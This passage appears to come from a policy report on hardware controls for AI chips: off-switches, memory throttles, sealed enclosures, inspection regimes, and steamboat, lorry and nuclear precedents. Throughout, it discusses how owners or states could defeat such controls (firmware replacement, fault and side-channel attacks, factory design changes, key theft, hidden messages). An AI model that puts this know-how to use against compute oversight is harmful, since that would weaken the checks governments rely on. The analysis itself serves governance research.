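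Anyone who wanted the chip to keep running would try to block the message, so Forzani also tested hiding it in ordinary sentences. Language models convert text into lists of numbers that represent its meaning. Forzani chose sentences whose numbers encoded the message, so recovering it required running a language model. The disguise was not good enough, because a statistical test of how predictable the text was could pick out the sentences, and the decoding program behaved differently from a model in normal use. Better hiding would not help if the chip received nothing from outside, which is why Petrie chose a dead man's switch.

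In *The AI Kill Switch*, Malek (2026) looked for the part of a chip where a restriction would slow AI most. Malek simulated a graphics processor and cut back different parts of its memory system. One effective target was shared memory, a small, fast memory inside each processor core. The core can use multiple banks of this memory at once, so making fewer banks available slows the flow of data. Malek then designed a circuit that reduces the number of available banks while the chip is running.

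Princeton makes Malek's full thesis available only on computers in one of its libraries, but Ma and Forzani, with Malek as a co-author, later published tests of the idea. They simulated an A100 and compared the shared-memory throttle with three that act on the L2 cache, a larger memory that all the cores use. The table shows how much speed the simulated chip lost when they cut each resource to an eighth of normal or made each delay eight times longer.

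| Throttle | Loss of speed when a model reads a prompt | Loss of speed when it writes an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller L2 cache | 80% | 3% |
| Slower L2 cache response | 3% | 80% |
| Less data per second from the L2 cache | 66% | 19% |
| Fewer shared-memory banks | 63% | 17% |

Throttling affects a model's reading and writing differently because the model processes a whole prompt at once but produces an answer one token at a time. No single throttle slows both very much, so a chip would need at least two. The shared-memory throttle took full effect within about 5,000 clock cycles. The slowest of the four to do so took about 80,000 cycles, which is only 57 microseconds on an A100.

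Ma and Forzani prefer throttling to a complete shutdown because other people may be doing harmless work on the same chip. In their tests on six programs unrelated to language models, the memory throttles slowed most of the programs far less than they slowed AI. The main exception was a simulation program that also relies on shared memory. Switching off processor cores slowed nearly everything.

But a throttled chip can still do harm. An 80 per cent loss of speed makes a task take five times as long, and an owner with enough chips could compensate by using five throttled chips in place of one. Ma and Forzani argue that the delay gives people time to investigate, or forces an AI system to switch to a smaller and less capable model. This is reasonable for an agent on a server that somebody is watching, but the delay offers much less protection against an owner who can wait.

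### Lost keys and broken links

Of the designs described here, Petrie's carries the greatest risk of stopping legitimate work, because its chips stop working whenever licences stop arriving. In case the network fails, Petrie proposes issuing licences that last for days and arranging other ways to deliver them, such as satellite links or storage devices carried to the site. The amount of data is manageable. At 16 bytes per challenge, a site with 100,000 chips and 10,000 blocks per chip would have to send 16 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. The licences sent back would be several times larger.

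This traffic creates a problem for sites that are disconnected from the internet to protect model weights. Random challenges look the same as encrypted data, so an intruder could try to smuggle out pieces of a model among them. Petrie acknowledges the concern but estimates that the challenges from some 600 blocks would total only about 10 kilobytes. Replacing many challenges would also reveal the theft, because the affected blocks would receive no usable licences and would stop.

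Losing the private key would be worse than losing the network, because every chip with the matching public key in its mask ROM would stop permanently once its allowance ran out, and no update could restore it. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted copies in several places, inside devices built to protect keys, and using different keys for different batches of chips so that one loss does not affect them all. A designer could also wire two public keys into each block and accept a licence signed with either matching private key. That would protect against the loss of one private key, but a thief could approve licences by stealing either one.

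A design flaw in the blocks could stop chips even if the licences kept arriving. Chipmakers already face this risk with every other component, and Petrie expects the usual testing to control it. An expired licence would do less harm if it triggered a throttle like Ma and Forzani's instead of a complete stop. A hospital with a broken connection could then keep using its chips at reduced speed, but so could a smuggler, and the chips would no longer be fully fail-safe.

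### Chips already in use

Security blocks can't be added to a finished chip. Petrie accepts that new hardware takes years to design and manufacture, and even longer to replace older chips, which would keep working and have no off-switch.

The 2024 firmware switch is a partial answer. Petrie estimated that it could reach existing chips within a year, provided they had signed firmware, protection against installing older versions and a secure place to record licences. Nvidia's documentation suggests that the H100 has all three, but doesn't include how much space is left for the licence record. Governments could require owners to install the update or make it a condition of buying more chips, and manufacturers could make it a condition of the warranty. Each updated chip could then produce signed evidence that it had the new firmware and would no longer accept the old. A later hardware switch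 would need nearly the same legal rules and process for approving owners, so regulators could set these up before chips with that switch arrived.

An off-switch added through a firmware update does little for stolen or smuggled chips, which need it most, because whoever holds them does not care about the warranty and will not install firmware that could switch the chips off. Petrie also expects the firmware version to be vulnerable to physical attack, although attacking thousands of chips might not be cheap.

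Petrie cites an estimate by Luke Emberson and David Owen that the total computing power of Nvidia chips in use doubles every ten months. If that continued and every new chip had security blocks, the older chips would provide less than 4 per cent of the total after four years. But their combined computing power would fall only as they broke down, so a large enough group of them could still train a powerful model.

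## How operators have treated sealed safety devices

The third premise is that the owner of a machine cannot cheaply and secretly remove or defeat its controller. Officials tested a similar idea on American river steamboats in the mid-nineteenth century, when they tried to fit boilers with safety devices that crews could not adjust. The crews had tools, made long voyages away from any inspector, and had strong reasons to disable the devices. Bernhardt (2008), in *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion*, reconstructed the main attempt from more than 800 pages of government letters.

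### Why crews wanted more pressure than was safe

Steamboats on the Mississippi and Ohio had to run against swift currents in shallow water, so builders gave them light, high-pressure engines. Early engines ran at 50 to 125 pounds per square inch (psi), and by the mid-1850s some ran at more than 200. Raising the pressure was the quickest way for a boat's engineer, the crew member who ran the engine, to get more power.

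Sometimes the extra power prevented an accident, because a strong current could sweep a weaker boat onto rocks or into another vessel. In 1840 the Senate Committee on Commerce counted 886 deaths from explosions and collapsed boilers, and 591 from snags, shipwrecks, gales and collisions. These figures do not support Bernhardt's claim that such accidents had drowned many more passengers than boiler explosions had killed.

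Crews also raised the pressure to win races, often with passengers urging them on. One captain, overtaken by another boat, jumped onto the safety valve and swore to win or blow up. Engineers more often hung five or six heavy wrenches on the valve's lever. If the valve's disc has an area of 12 square inches and the lever multiplies the force of a hanging weight by ten, a 132-pound weight keeps the valve shut until the pressure reaches 110 psi (132 × 10 / 12). Five 6-pound wrenches raise that limit by 25 psi (30 × 10 / 12), and the engineer can take them off before an inspector comes aboard.

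The Senate Committee on Commerce rejected the argument by opponents of regulation that owners would protect their property and engineers would protect their own lives. Owners ran their boats through agents, who might judge their own work by the profits. Insurance reduced the owners' losses without making passengers any safer, and engineers grew used to danger. Inspection under an 1838 law had not helped much either, because some inspectors issued certificates without boarding the boat. The committee wanted every boiler to have two safety valves, including one that the engineer could open but not otherwise reach.

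### What the 1852 Act required

In August 1852 the U.S. Congress passed a much stricter Steamboat Act. It limited a new boiler of standard size, 42 inches across and made of quarter-inch iron, to a working pressure of 110 psi. Inspectors had to test each high-pressure boiler with water at one and a half times its working pressure.

The Act also took some control away from the crew. Inspectors could have one safety valve "taken wholly from the control" of everyone navigating the boat, and their certificate had to state how they had secured it against interference. High-pressure boilers had to have metal alloys on their flues, the pipes that carry hot gas from the fire through the boiler's water. The alloys would melt at a set temperature and let steam escape. For the outer boilers, this was the temperature corresponding to the highest permitted pressure, and for the inner boilers, it was the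 temperature corresponding to 10 psi more.

A locked valve could not replace the alloy because the valve responds only to pressure. Like a fusible plug, the alloy also guarded against low water, which most experts considered the main cause of explosions. The water typically stood only an inch above a steamboat's flues, and if it fell below them, the flues could give way while the pressure gauge still read normal.

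Under the Act, anyone who intentionally overloaded or obstructed a safety valve, or interfered with a device that warned of danger, faced a $200 fine and up to 18 months in prison. Inspectors licensed engineers for one year at a time and could revoke a licence for negligence. They also had to examine boats between the annual inspections.

### How Evans's safety guard worked

Cadwallader Evans, an inventor in Pittsburgh, had been selling a device that used such an alloy since about 1840. His father, Oliver Evans, had pioneered the high-pressure engine in America. The improved "safety guard" of 1850 worked as follows:

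1. A tube, closed at the bottom, ran down through the boiler to the top of a flue. A cup at its lower end held the alloy.
2. A stem with blades at its tip stood in the alloy, which held it still while solid.
3. If the flue became too hot, the alloy melted and the stem turned.
4. The turning stem released a weight, which opened a relief valve.
5. Once the alloy had hardened again, the engineer could reset the guard.

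The closed tube solved a problem with simpler devices, in which the steam pressed directly on the alloy. Researchers at the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, had found in the 1830s that this pressure separated the alloy's ingredients. The metals with lower melting points escaped, leaving mainly lead, which melts at about 600°F (320°C), far too hot to give a useful warning.

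Because the guard responded to the heat of the flue, it could detect low water at any pressure. Thomas Haldeman, a steamboat captain who championed the device and later became an inspector, had seen it act at 150 psi with plenty of water in the boiler, and at no more than 50 psi when the water had dropped below the flues.

Like Watt's governor, the guard worked without a program, a message or anyone's judgement. The governor benefited the mill owner all day by keeping the speed steady, but the crew noticed the guard only when it interrupted them.

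### How the Treasury promoted the guard

Before the Act, Evans had sold only about 125 guards. The best model cost $150, and most buyers chose a $20 version that sounded an alarm without releasing the steam.

The Treasury, which ran the new inspection service, changed that. William Gouge, a senior official there, read a treatise by Evans and became convinced that only Evans's device used the alloy properly. The Act required crews to carry the alloy "in a suitable manner" but did not define the phrase. The supervising inspectors, who each oversaw a district, had left the choice of method to local inspectors, but in practice boat owners decided. Many owners put the alloy in open tubes, where the steam could separate its components. In April 1854, at the Treasury's urging, the supervisors resolved that the alloy had to be shielded from the steam's pressure. They did not name Evans's guard, but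 Evans held the patent on putting the alloy in a closed cup.

Owners objected to the expense, and engineers objected to the monopoly. Groups in Pittsburgh and Cincinnati petitioned Congress to buy the patent and let everyone use it. Evans died later that year, and his widow, Jane, took over the business. In 1855 she complained that inspectors in Pittsburgh and St Louis were letting boats leave without properly fitted alloy. She said this had cost her at least $2,000 in sales.

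Bernhardt estimates that 300 to 400 steamboats had guards by 1856, or about half of those on the western rivers. The estimate uses government shipments of alloy and assumes one piece per guard. It may be too high, because some pieces may have stayed in storage, and it does not show how many guards worked.

### An alloy that melted at the wrong temperature

The government had its first alloys made at the Washington Navy Yard. Their melting points varied so much that the corresponding pressures differed by up to 40 psi. Gouge then tried to buy alloy from Evans, who wanted a salary of $1,500 a year and would not reveal the method. After Gouge refused, the work went to James Booth, a chemist at the US Mint in Philadelphia. Gouge also proposed obtaining some of Evans's alloy secretly so that Booth could analyse it.

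Booth had difficulty because most mixtures of tin and lead soften gradually, passing through a thick, sticky state in which the stem might or might not turn. A mixture of seven parts tin to four parts lead melted fairly sharply, but at too low a temperature for the highest-pressure boilers. For pressures above 130 psi, Booth could not determine the melting point of any mixture more closely than 10 to 30°F.

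That was a large error for a boiler, because at these pressures each extra degree Fahrenheit in the boiling water corresponds to about 2 psi. An uncertainty of 10 to 30°F therefore meant 20 to 60 psi, yet the Act required the alloys on the inner and outer boilers to melt only 10 psi, or about 5°F, apart. Booth, the government's own chemist, could not achieve that precision, and he came to doubt that Evans ever had.

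Booth's first table of melting points stopped at 110 psi, and he proposed using simple plugs for higher pressures. Bernhardt suspects that many high-pressure boats used guards with low-pressure alloy, which would explain why engineers complained of constant false alarms. Alloys that melted too late were more dangerous. In tests aboard the steamboat *Reindeer* in 1856, alloys intended for 140 and 150 psi melted at least 10 to 15°F too late.

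James McCord, an inspector at St Louis, collected reports from about 80 boats and found that the alloys had melted at pressures 10 to 30 psi away from the correct ones. Gouge replied that McCord had misunderstood the guard, which measured heat and was supposed to act at a lower pressure when water was low. This was true but did not answer the complaint, because temperature and pressure rise together while water covers the flues, so an accurate alloy should then melt at nearly the same pressure every time. Booth had also found the alloys unreliable when judged by temperature alone.

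### Tampering and revolt

Crews disabled the guards long before the government became involved. On the steamboat *West Wind* in 1842, the guard went off four or five times on one trip up the Mississippi. The engineer reset it each time until he grew tired of this and fastened down its lever. One of the boiler's flues later collapsed. In 1854 James Curry, an inspector at New Orleans, reported revoking twelve engineers' licences in a year, mostly for overloading safety valves or fastening down guards and similar devices.

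An explosion could destroy the evidence of tampering. The *Princess* blew up in Louisiana in February 1859, killing scores of people, although each of its boilers had a large Evans guard. Haldeman guessed that the crew had tied the guards down, but the wreck was too badly damaged for inspectors to tell. A grand jury blamed low water. It also learned that the guards had released steam twice before under the same assistant engineer, so they had apparently worked then.

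Two of the engineers' associations set out their objections to the guard in 1854. The engineers in Wheeling, Virginia, called the alloy a complete failure. They said it needed more heat to melt the second time, and that they would rather rely on gauges, an ordinary safety valve and a sober, experienced engineer. The St Louis association, which represented 280 engineers, pointed out that chemists disagreed about the melting points of such alloys. It also argued that engineers now had to pass strict examinations and answer for their mistakes, so the public no longer needed a machine to protect it from them. Some engineers feared that a self-acting guard would let owners hire less skilled men at lower wages.

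By 1859 many inspectors had joined the opposition. Benjamin Crawford, the supervising inspector at Pittsburgh, had tried in 1858 to have the 1854 resolution withdrawn, and a colleague tried again in 1859. Both attempts failed. That September, an engineer said in an affidavit that Charles Ross, the supervising inspector at St Louis, had told him to fill a troublesome guard with lead.

Ross denied this but told the Treasury that the guards were a useless expense. According to Ross, every high-pressure passenger boat that had exploded in the West in the previous four years had carried them, and no guard had given the alarm. This was weak evidence against the design, because a tied-down guard cannot give an alarm.

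Howell Cobb, the Treasury Secretary, warned the supervisors that if officials enforced only the laws they liked, the country would have "anarchy instead of regular government". The supervisors who replied promised to enforce the law, but Crawford admitted that inspectors and river men opposed the guards. The Treasury could do little because the Act let the supervisors write the detailed rules. The guard fell out of use in the early 1860s, and in 1871 a new law allowed plugs of plain tin instead.

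### Was the alloy or the incentive to blame?

Bernhardt concludes that nobody can now judge how well the guard worked, because the conditions of the experiments are unknown and crews may rarely have let it operate. Still, the records contain good evidence of both technical and incentive failures.

Booth's laboratory experiments in Philadelphia are the best evidence of the technical failure. Booth worked for the government and was trying to make the alloy succeed, yet the results supported the engineers' complaints. Prejudice among people on the rivers cannot explain those results.

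The best evidence that incentives mattered is that crews had for decades been overloading the ordinary safety valve, which contained no alloy. Even an accurate guard would have released steam in the middle of a race, and some engineers would still have tied it down.

Each problem made the other worse. False alarms gave even careful engineers a reason to disable the guard, and a disabled guard could not build a record of preventing accidents. A control on AI chips that often stops legitimate work will likewise give honest owners, as well as dishonest ones, a reason to bypass it.

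Another objection was that safety devices make people careless. Booth was at first unwilling to trade an engineer's care for an alloy that was not entirely reliable, but he later decided that the government could not take too many precautions. The US Navy later held that safety plugs encourage negligence. This concern is reasonable when a crew trusts a device that may not work, but it does not explain why Evans's guard failed, because most crews distrusted it from the start.

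In the early 1990s, Nancy Leveson, who had co-written the study of the Therac-25 accidents, compared early steam boilers with computer software. She argued that the first boiler safety devices worked poorly because their inventors did not understand why boilers exploded. She also criticised the inventors for seeking technical solutions without considering the people and organisations that would use them. She saw software engineers making similar mistakes. Her criticism about users fits Evans's guard better than the one about explosions, because the guard's designers knew that low water was dangerous but gave too little thought to how a busy engineer would respond to repeated false alarms.

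Punishment had some effect. After the steamboat *Panola* exploded in 1859, its engineer pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour and paid a $200 fine. Crawford reported that complaints about the guards almost stopped afterwards. But prosecutors acted only after an explosion, and Bernhardt doubts that the effect lasted. Losing a licence was probably a stronger deterrent for most engineers, because they could not legally work without one.

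Stronger boilers may have saved more lives than any of these measures. Bernhardt cites a 1993 statistical analysis by David Denault, who could not show that the inspection service had reduced the rate of deaths and injuries. Denault attributed most of the decline in explosions to better knowledge of boiler materials. Thicker boiler plate produces no false alarms and has no lever for an engineer to tie down. As a control on AI computing, a network link that is physically too slow for large-scale training has the same advantages, although an owner could still replace it.

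### Speed limiters and tachographs in lorries

Heavy lorries in the European Union must have a limiter that stops the engine from driving them faster than 90 km/h. They also carry a tachograph, which records their speed, distance and the driver's working hours. As on the steamboats, the people who could gain from exceeding the limit operate the machine unsupervised for days at a time.

A sensor on the gearbox sends pulses to the tachograph, which often passes the speed reading on to the limiter. Some drivers have defeated both devices by putting a strong magnet on the sensor, which makes a moving lorry appear parked. The limiter then gets a false speed reading, as a Watt governor does when its belt slips. The driver can remove the magnet in seconds without breaking a seal.

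European rules therefore use several ways to detect tampering:

- Seals protect the connections between the sensor, the tachograph and the vehicle. Only authorised people may break them, and an approved workshop must replace them within seven days.
- An approved workshop must inspect the tachograph at least every two years.
- Newer tachographs compare the gearbox sensor with an independent measurement of the lorry's motion, which can reveal a magnet even when every seal is intact.
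- The newest models can also report possible tampering by radio to officers at the roadside. The officers use these reports to decide which lorries to stop, and cannot issue a fine on the strength of the radio signal alone.

A determined driver may still get away with cheating on a single trip, but to cheat for years, the driver would have to keep the two motion readings consistent and pass every inspection. Ansari recommends this tamper-evident approach for AI hardware.

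Operators can also tolerate the limiter more easily than Evans's guard, because it acts at a known speed and does not stop the vehicle. A haulage company that obeys the rule loses little business if its competitors have to obey it too. The steamboat inspectors never enforced their rules so evenly. Crawford complained that lax enforcement in St Louis made it harder to enforce the rules around Pittsburgh, since boats from both districts worked the same rivers. Controls on AI chips would face the same problem if some countries enforced them and others did not.

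Caps on AI chips would also have to be far more reliable than a device on a single boat or lorry. If each cap in a cluster of 100,000 chips wrongly stopped its chip once every ten years on average, the cluster would have about 10,000 false stops a year, or 27 a day. A single stopped chip can interrupt a training run that uses all the others. Operators would soon want a quick way to override the caps, and anyone trying to evade the limit could use the same override.

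## Tampering with a chip in one's own possession

Someone who owns AI chips can keep them in a private building for years and use any tools they can buy. A steamboat engineer could disable a safety guard by fastening down its lever, but a limit inside a chip is much harder to reach because it may consist of a few thousand transistors among tens of billions. The third premise, that the owner cannot cheaply and secretly defeat the controller, is therefore easier to satisfy for a chip than for a boiler. How well it holds depends on who the owner is and whether anyone inspects the chips.

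### Degrees of protection

No device is tamper-proof against everyone. O'Gara and colleagues call a device "tamper-proof" if no relevant attacker has the ability and budget to defeat it, and "tamper-resistant" if only some attackers can afford to defeat it. The same device can therefore be tamper-proof against a company but only tamper-resistant against a government. Tamper-evident devices only leave traces for an inspector to find, while tamper-respondent devices react to the attack, for instance by erasing their secret keys.

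The US government grades such protections under FIPS 140-3, its standard for devices that store keys and encrypt data, which has four levels of security (Cooper and Schaffer, *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules*, 2019). According to NIST, the American standards agency, laboratories test each product, and a joint American and Canadian programme reviews the results before validating the product. AMD's *Physical Security* (2024) summarises the physical requirements.

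| Level | Physical requirements | Kind of protection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | production-grade parts with a standard coating | almost none |
| 2 | signs of any tampering; a covering that hides the workings | tamper-evident |
| 3 | a strong enclosure that erases unprotected secrets if someone tampers with a cover or door | tamper-respondent at the openings |
| 4 | detection and response over the whole enclosure; protection against abnormal operating conditions and deliberately induced faults | tamper-respondent throughout |

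In 2025 Petrie and Aarne counted four products at level 4, sold by IBM and Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, although researchers had broken an older IBM device. The makers publish little about how the protections work, as is common in hardware security. This secrecy may be acceptable to a bank, but rival governments would want to examine any device used to police a treaty between them.

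FIPS 140-3 is also meant to protect cryptographic keys, not to limit computing. A level 4 device can keep its owner's keys from thieves by erasing them. An AI chip that has lost its keys can still multiply numbers, so a level 4 enclosure would not by itself stop an owner from using the chip after breaking in.

### Three kinds of attacker

Ansari divides potential attackers into commercial firms, well-funded groups outside government, and states.

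A commercial firm might tamper with its chips to avoid licence costs or reporting rules. Its most realistic attacks, which need no laboratory, are replacing poorly protected firmware, rearranging its work to mislead a monitor, and exploiting a mistake in how a chip checks licences. Ansari thinks existing techniques such as signed firmware can in principle deal with these attacks. Petrie and Aarne expect a firm to involve only a few trusted people, because other employees might report it. However, they note that dozens of Volkswagen employees took part in cheating on emissions tests.

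A well-funded group in a country with lax enforcement could attack the hardware itself. It could use commercially available equipment to infer secrets from a chip's power use or to cause errors by disturbing its power supply. Ansari expects such groups to attack selected chips rather than work on an industrial scale.

States have laboratories that can take a chip apart, work out its design and alter its wiring. But they have to alter each chip individually. Suppose each alteration takes a week and a laboratory has ten suitable machines. Altering 10,000 chips would take 1,000 weeks, or about 19 years, and the chips would be obsolete long before the work was finished. With 1,000 machines the job would take ten weeks, but buying and staffing them would be expensive and hard to hide.

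Ansari considers it economically implausible for even a highly capable state to edit or probe thousands of chips individually. Petrie and Aarne are less sure, because a state that had openly abandoned a treaty could assign thousands of experts to find a weakness and then turn the attack into a routine procedure. The disagreement depends on how much each additional chip would cost to unlock, which Petrie and Aarne say is difficult to estimate.

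According to O'Gara and colleagues, the microscopes and ion-beam tools that attackers use are getting cheaper. But Petrie points out that the smallest features of advanced AI chips are already finer than most common editing tools can resolve.

An attacker who acts before the chips are sold can avoid tampering with them one by one. A hidden change to the design, or to the patterns a factory prints, affects every chip in the production run. Ansari regards this as the more serious threat from states. A state might even take part legitimately, because countries bound by a treaty may insist on helping to design its safeguards. Petrie and Aarne give the example of a state that steers the design of an enclosure so that it is vulnerable to one particular kind of laser.

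Petrie would detect changes made in the factory by taking apart a random sample of finished chips, photographing their circuits and looking for unauthorised modifications. This would miss a weakness in the approved design, because every chip would match that design. Only a review of the design can find such a weakness. O'Gara and colleagues add that the growing complexity of chips, which makes them harder to attack, also makes hidden changes harder to find.

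Today's AI chips were not designed to resist tampering by their owners. The H100's security features support confidential computing, which hides a customer's data from the company whose servers process it. Makers of confidential-computing chips generally exclude sophisticated physical attacks from their guarantees. In 2025, researchers with physical access to the machines defeated the protections on leading manufacturers' processors. A usage cap that relied on the same features would also be vulnerable to physical attacks.

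### The odds against unlocking thousands of blocks

Petrie's off-switch makes each chip more expensive to unlock by dividing the job among thousands of security blocks, each of which withholds an operation the chip needs. Physical attacks are unreliable, and a botched alteration may destroy that operation. Suppose an attacker can disable a block without damage 99.9 per cent of the time, and has to disable 5,000 of a chip's 10,000 blocks. The chance of succeeding every time is

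0.999^5000 = 0.0067

or about one in 150. To obtain 10,000 unlocked chips, the attacker would have to start with about 1.5 million. If each chip had only one block, the same attacker would unlock 999 chips in every 1,000.

The result depends heavily on the attacker's skill. An attacker who succeeds on each block 99.99 per cent of the time would unlock 61 per cent of the chips. Bringing the odds back to one in 150 would take ten times as many blocks. By Petrie's estimate of block size, these would occupy about 5 per cent of an H100 instead of 0.5 per cent.

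The calculation also assumes that one mistake ruins the whole chip, but chipmakers routinely sell chips with a few defective cores switched off. If the 5,000 blocks were spread evenly over 100 cores, each core would have 50 blocks and would survive the attack with probability 0.999^50, or 95 per cent, so the attacker would lose about five cores. Blocks therefore give more protection in the parts that all the cores share, such as the junctions that route data across the chip.

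Adding more identical blocks does not protect against a flaw they all share, such as a way of forging licences. If an attacker has a 1 per cent chance of finding such a flaw, that is already greater than the one in 150 chance of succeeding by attacking the blocks individually.

This is why Petrie would mix several kinds of block in each chip. Petrie also suggests making several physical layouts from the same design, so that a method worked out for one layout might not work on the others. If a chip needs two kinds of block, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of a fatal flaw, the chance that both have one is 0.01 per cent. The true figure will be higher if the two kinds share something, such as a random-number generator or a design team.

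### FlexHEG's sealed enclosure

FlexHEG pairs each AI chip with a guarantee processor that supervises it. For the design's main physical defence, Petrie and colleagues would seal the AI chip, its memory and the guarantee processor in an enclosure that detects attempts to open it. For example, a fine conducting mesh could run through the walls, and a circuit inside would continuously measure the mesh's electrical properties, which would change if someone cut or drilled it. Other sensors could detect unusual temperatures, voltages or radiation.

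A battery would keep the sensors working when the chip was unplugged. In the 2024 design by Petrie and colleagues, losing battery power as well would trigger the same response as a break-in.

On detecting tampering, the enclosure would always erase the chip's secrets, including the private key the chip uses to sign statements about its use. Without that key, the chip could no longer prove that it was following the rules. Erasing the key is enough if the owner has to provide such proof. If the owner no longer cares about proof, the enclosure must also disable the chip. It could do so by writing to thousands of antifuses spread through the circuits, releasing a damaging voltage from a capacitor, or igniting a thin layer of reactive material on the chip's surface. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes chips of this kind as tamper-evident chips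 with enforcement built in, and estimates that they are one to five years away.

A self-destruct mechanism would be an attractive target for sabotage. Petrie and colleagues would therefore keep the sensors and the response separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could trigger them remotely. In this respect the enclosure is more like Watt's governor than the guarantee processor is, because it responds to a physical disturbance and accepts no commands.

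Heat is the main engineering obstacle. Existing level 4 enclosures protect small, cool devices, but an H100 gives off about 700 watts. In their 2024 report, Petrie and colleagues calculated that a solid copper wall 2 centimetres thick would keep a 700-watt chip about 42°C hotter than the outside. Openings for air or coolant would help but would also give an attacker a way in. One suggestion is to pass the air through metal foam, which leaves no straight path for a tool.

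Repairs are another difficulty. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, it had 466 interruptions in 54 days, and hardware faults caused 78 per cent of the unexpected ones. With one chip per enclosure, technicians could replace the whole unit. Petrie and Aarne think larger enclosures would be quicker to develop, but these would need spare chips sealed inside, and one successful break-in would expose every chip in the enclosure.

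False alarms would do more damage here than in a cap that only stops a chip, because each one could destroy the chip. Even with one false alarm per enclosure every 100 years, a cluster of 100,000 chips would lose about 1,000 chips a year.

In August 2024, Petrie and colleagues were unsure whether states could break the best enclosures. By April 2025, Petrie and Aarne had concluded that states "can likely compromise" them. According to Ansari, as of April 2026 nobody had tested either FlexHEG or the off-switch made of security blocks against physical attack.

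### Nuclear seals and locks

Nuclear security uses locks, which prevent use, and seals, which only show that someone has opened a container. American nuclear weapons have had coded locks, called permissive action links, since the 1960s, and some versions stop accepting codes after several wrong attempts. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) put seals on stores of nuclear material and equipment, and leave cameras to record them between visits.

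A FlexHEG enclosure that can destroy its chip works more like the lock. But the United States put locks on its own weapons, guarded the weapons itself and wanted the locks to work, while the owner of an AI chip may want the enclosure to fail. The IAEA's seals are a closer comparison because they have to work in buildings controlled by the party under inspection.

Petrie and Aarne think that seals and continuous video would be fairly simple to adapt to AI chips, since most data centres already have cameras. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) also recommends tamper-evident seals, along with motion sensors, as an extra layer that manufacturers could add at the end of production. Petrie and Aarne mention research suggesting that people can defeat some Cold War seal designs, but they argue that it would still be difficult to defeat the seals on a large share of a data centre's chips without anyone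 noticing.

Nuclear inspectors can find smuggled material at a border by detecting its radiation, but a smuggled AI chip gives off no such signal for chip inspectors to detect.

### What inspectors would need

Ansari proposes a standard under which cheating would cost firms and well-funded groups more than complying, and tampering by states would leave evidence that can be found later. This standard is more realistic than absolute resistance, but it depends on people as well as hardware.

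Inspectors first need to know which chips exist and where they are. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), the policy researcher Haydn Belfield suggests giving each advanced chip a unique identity, recording it in a registry and auditing who has held it. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would go further and gather nearly all AI chips into declared, monitored sites, where inspectors could check how owners were using the chips or that they had switched them off.

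Inspectors also need the right to choose chips at random and examine them closely. Suppose an owner has tampered with 1,000 of the 100,000 chips at a site. If inspectors examine 300, the chance of finding at least one altered chip is

1 − 0.99^300 = 0.95

But if the owner has altered only ten chips, inspectors would have to examine about 26,000 to have the same chance. Random inspection therefore works well against an owner who has to defeat the meter or licence check on every chip, but poorly against one who needs only a handful of altered chips, for instance to connect groups that are supposed to stay separate.

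Inspectors would need to track broken and missing chips as closely as working ones, because, as Petrie and Aarne warn, a firm could tamper with a few chips and report them as lost. If a country had 5 million H100s and inspectors accepted unexplained losses of 0.5 per cent, 25,000 chips could disappear. Together, those chips could reach the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP in under 12 days. Inspectors would therefore have to collect failed chips or see them destroyed.

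The visits would also have to be frequent. A cluster of 100,000 H100s can perform 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days, so an annual inspection might find the evidence eleven months after the owner had trained a prohibited model and copied it elsewhere. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each enclosure could regularly send a signal that all is well, and inspectors could investigate any that stopped sending it. This would shorten the delay without stationing inspectors at the site.

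Ansari rates physical inspection as deployable today, though labour-intensive, and cites Barnett and colleagues, who found no technological obstacle to periodic visits. The most demanding audits, which combine short-notice visits, destructive tests and continuous monitoring for deception, are not yet feasible.

With a registry and frequent random inspections, the third premise is reasonable for commercial data centres. A firm would have to alter thousands of chips, keep its staff quiet and hope that inspectors didn't sample the altered ones. The premise is weaker for a state cheating in secret, because the state could assign hundreds of specialists to the work and might have influenced the design. Foreign intelligence agencies and whistleblowers would then matter as much as the seals.

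### Stolen chips and expelled inspectors

Tamper-evident seals do not deter a thief or smuggler, because no inspector will visit to check them. A registry may show that a chip is missing, but only a device that stops the chip from working can limit what the new owner does with it. Tamper resistance therefore matters much more than tamper evidence for stolen or smuggled chips. The off-switch or enclosure has to make unlocking thousands of chips more expensive than obtaining the computing some other way.

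A state can also refuse to let inspectors in. In December 2002, North Korea removed the IAEA's seals and cameras from its nuclear complex at Yongbyon and expelled the inspectors. The rest of the world knew immediately, as the safeguards were designed to ensure, but that knowledge did not stop North Korea from testing a nuclear weapon in October 2006.

Other governments had almost four years to respond to North Korea. A state that seized 100,000 H100s with no working limits could train a prohibited model in a month. Enclosures that were slow to defeat would give other governments longer to respond. If the state could unlock 1,000 chips a week, unlocking them all would take almost two years, though it could start training on the first few thousand much sooner.

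Petrie and Aarne argue that a system need only make violations expensive and risky enough to deter most states, and offer the Biological Weapons Convention as a precedent. That precedent is discouraging, because the convention has no routine inspections and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme for years after joining. Nuclear inspections are a better model, but they too depend on the inspected country's consent, and the IAEA cannot shut down a reactor remotely.

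## Who sets the limit and who may change it

The owner of a Watt engine chose its speed, wanted the governor to hold that speed, and could have a mechanic change it. A government, a group of governments or a chipmaker would choose the limit on an AI chip, and some owners would rather not have one. The steamboats are a closer precedent, since inspectors set the maximum boiler pressure and could lock a safety valve so the crew could not adjust it. The pressure that bursts a quarter-inch iron boiler does not change from year to year, so the fourth premise, that the rule will not need changing faster than owners replace the hardware, was reasonable for boilers. It is probably false for AI chips, because better algorithms and faster chips keep changing what a given limit allows.

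### The trouble with a limit that can change

Ansari cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise the threshold in the European Union's AI Act from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP and review it periodically. The Act allows officials to update the written threshold. If the threshold were wired into AI chips, every chip already sold would keep the old one.

To change a limit after a chip is sold, someone must get a message to the chip signed with a key it accepts. A thief who copies the key can loosen the limit on every chip that accepts it. An owner who prefers the old limit can block the message, and an attacker can look for flaws in the circuit that receives it. The rightful keyholder might also abuse the key, for example by threatening to stop another country's chips during a trade dispute.

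Elections can also change who holds the key. President Biden issued Executive Order 14110, which set the American reporting thresholds, and President Trump revoked it 15 months later. If the White House had held a signing key, it would have passed from Biden to Trump with the office.

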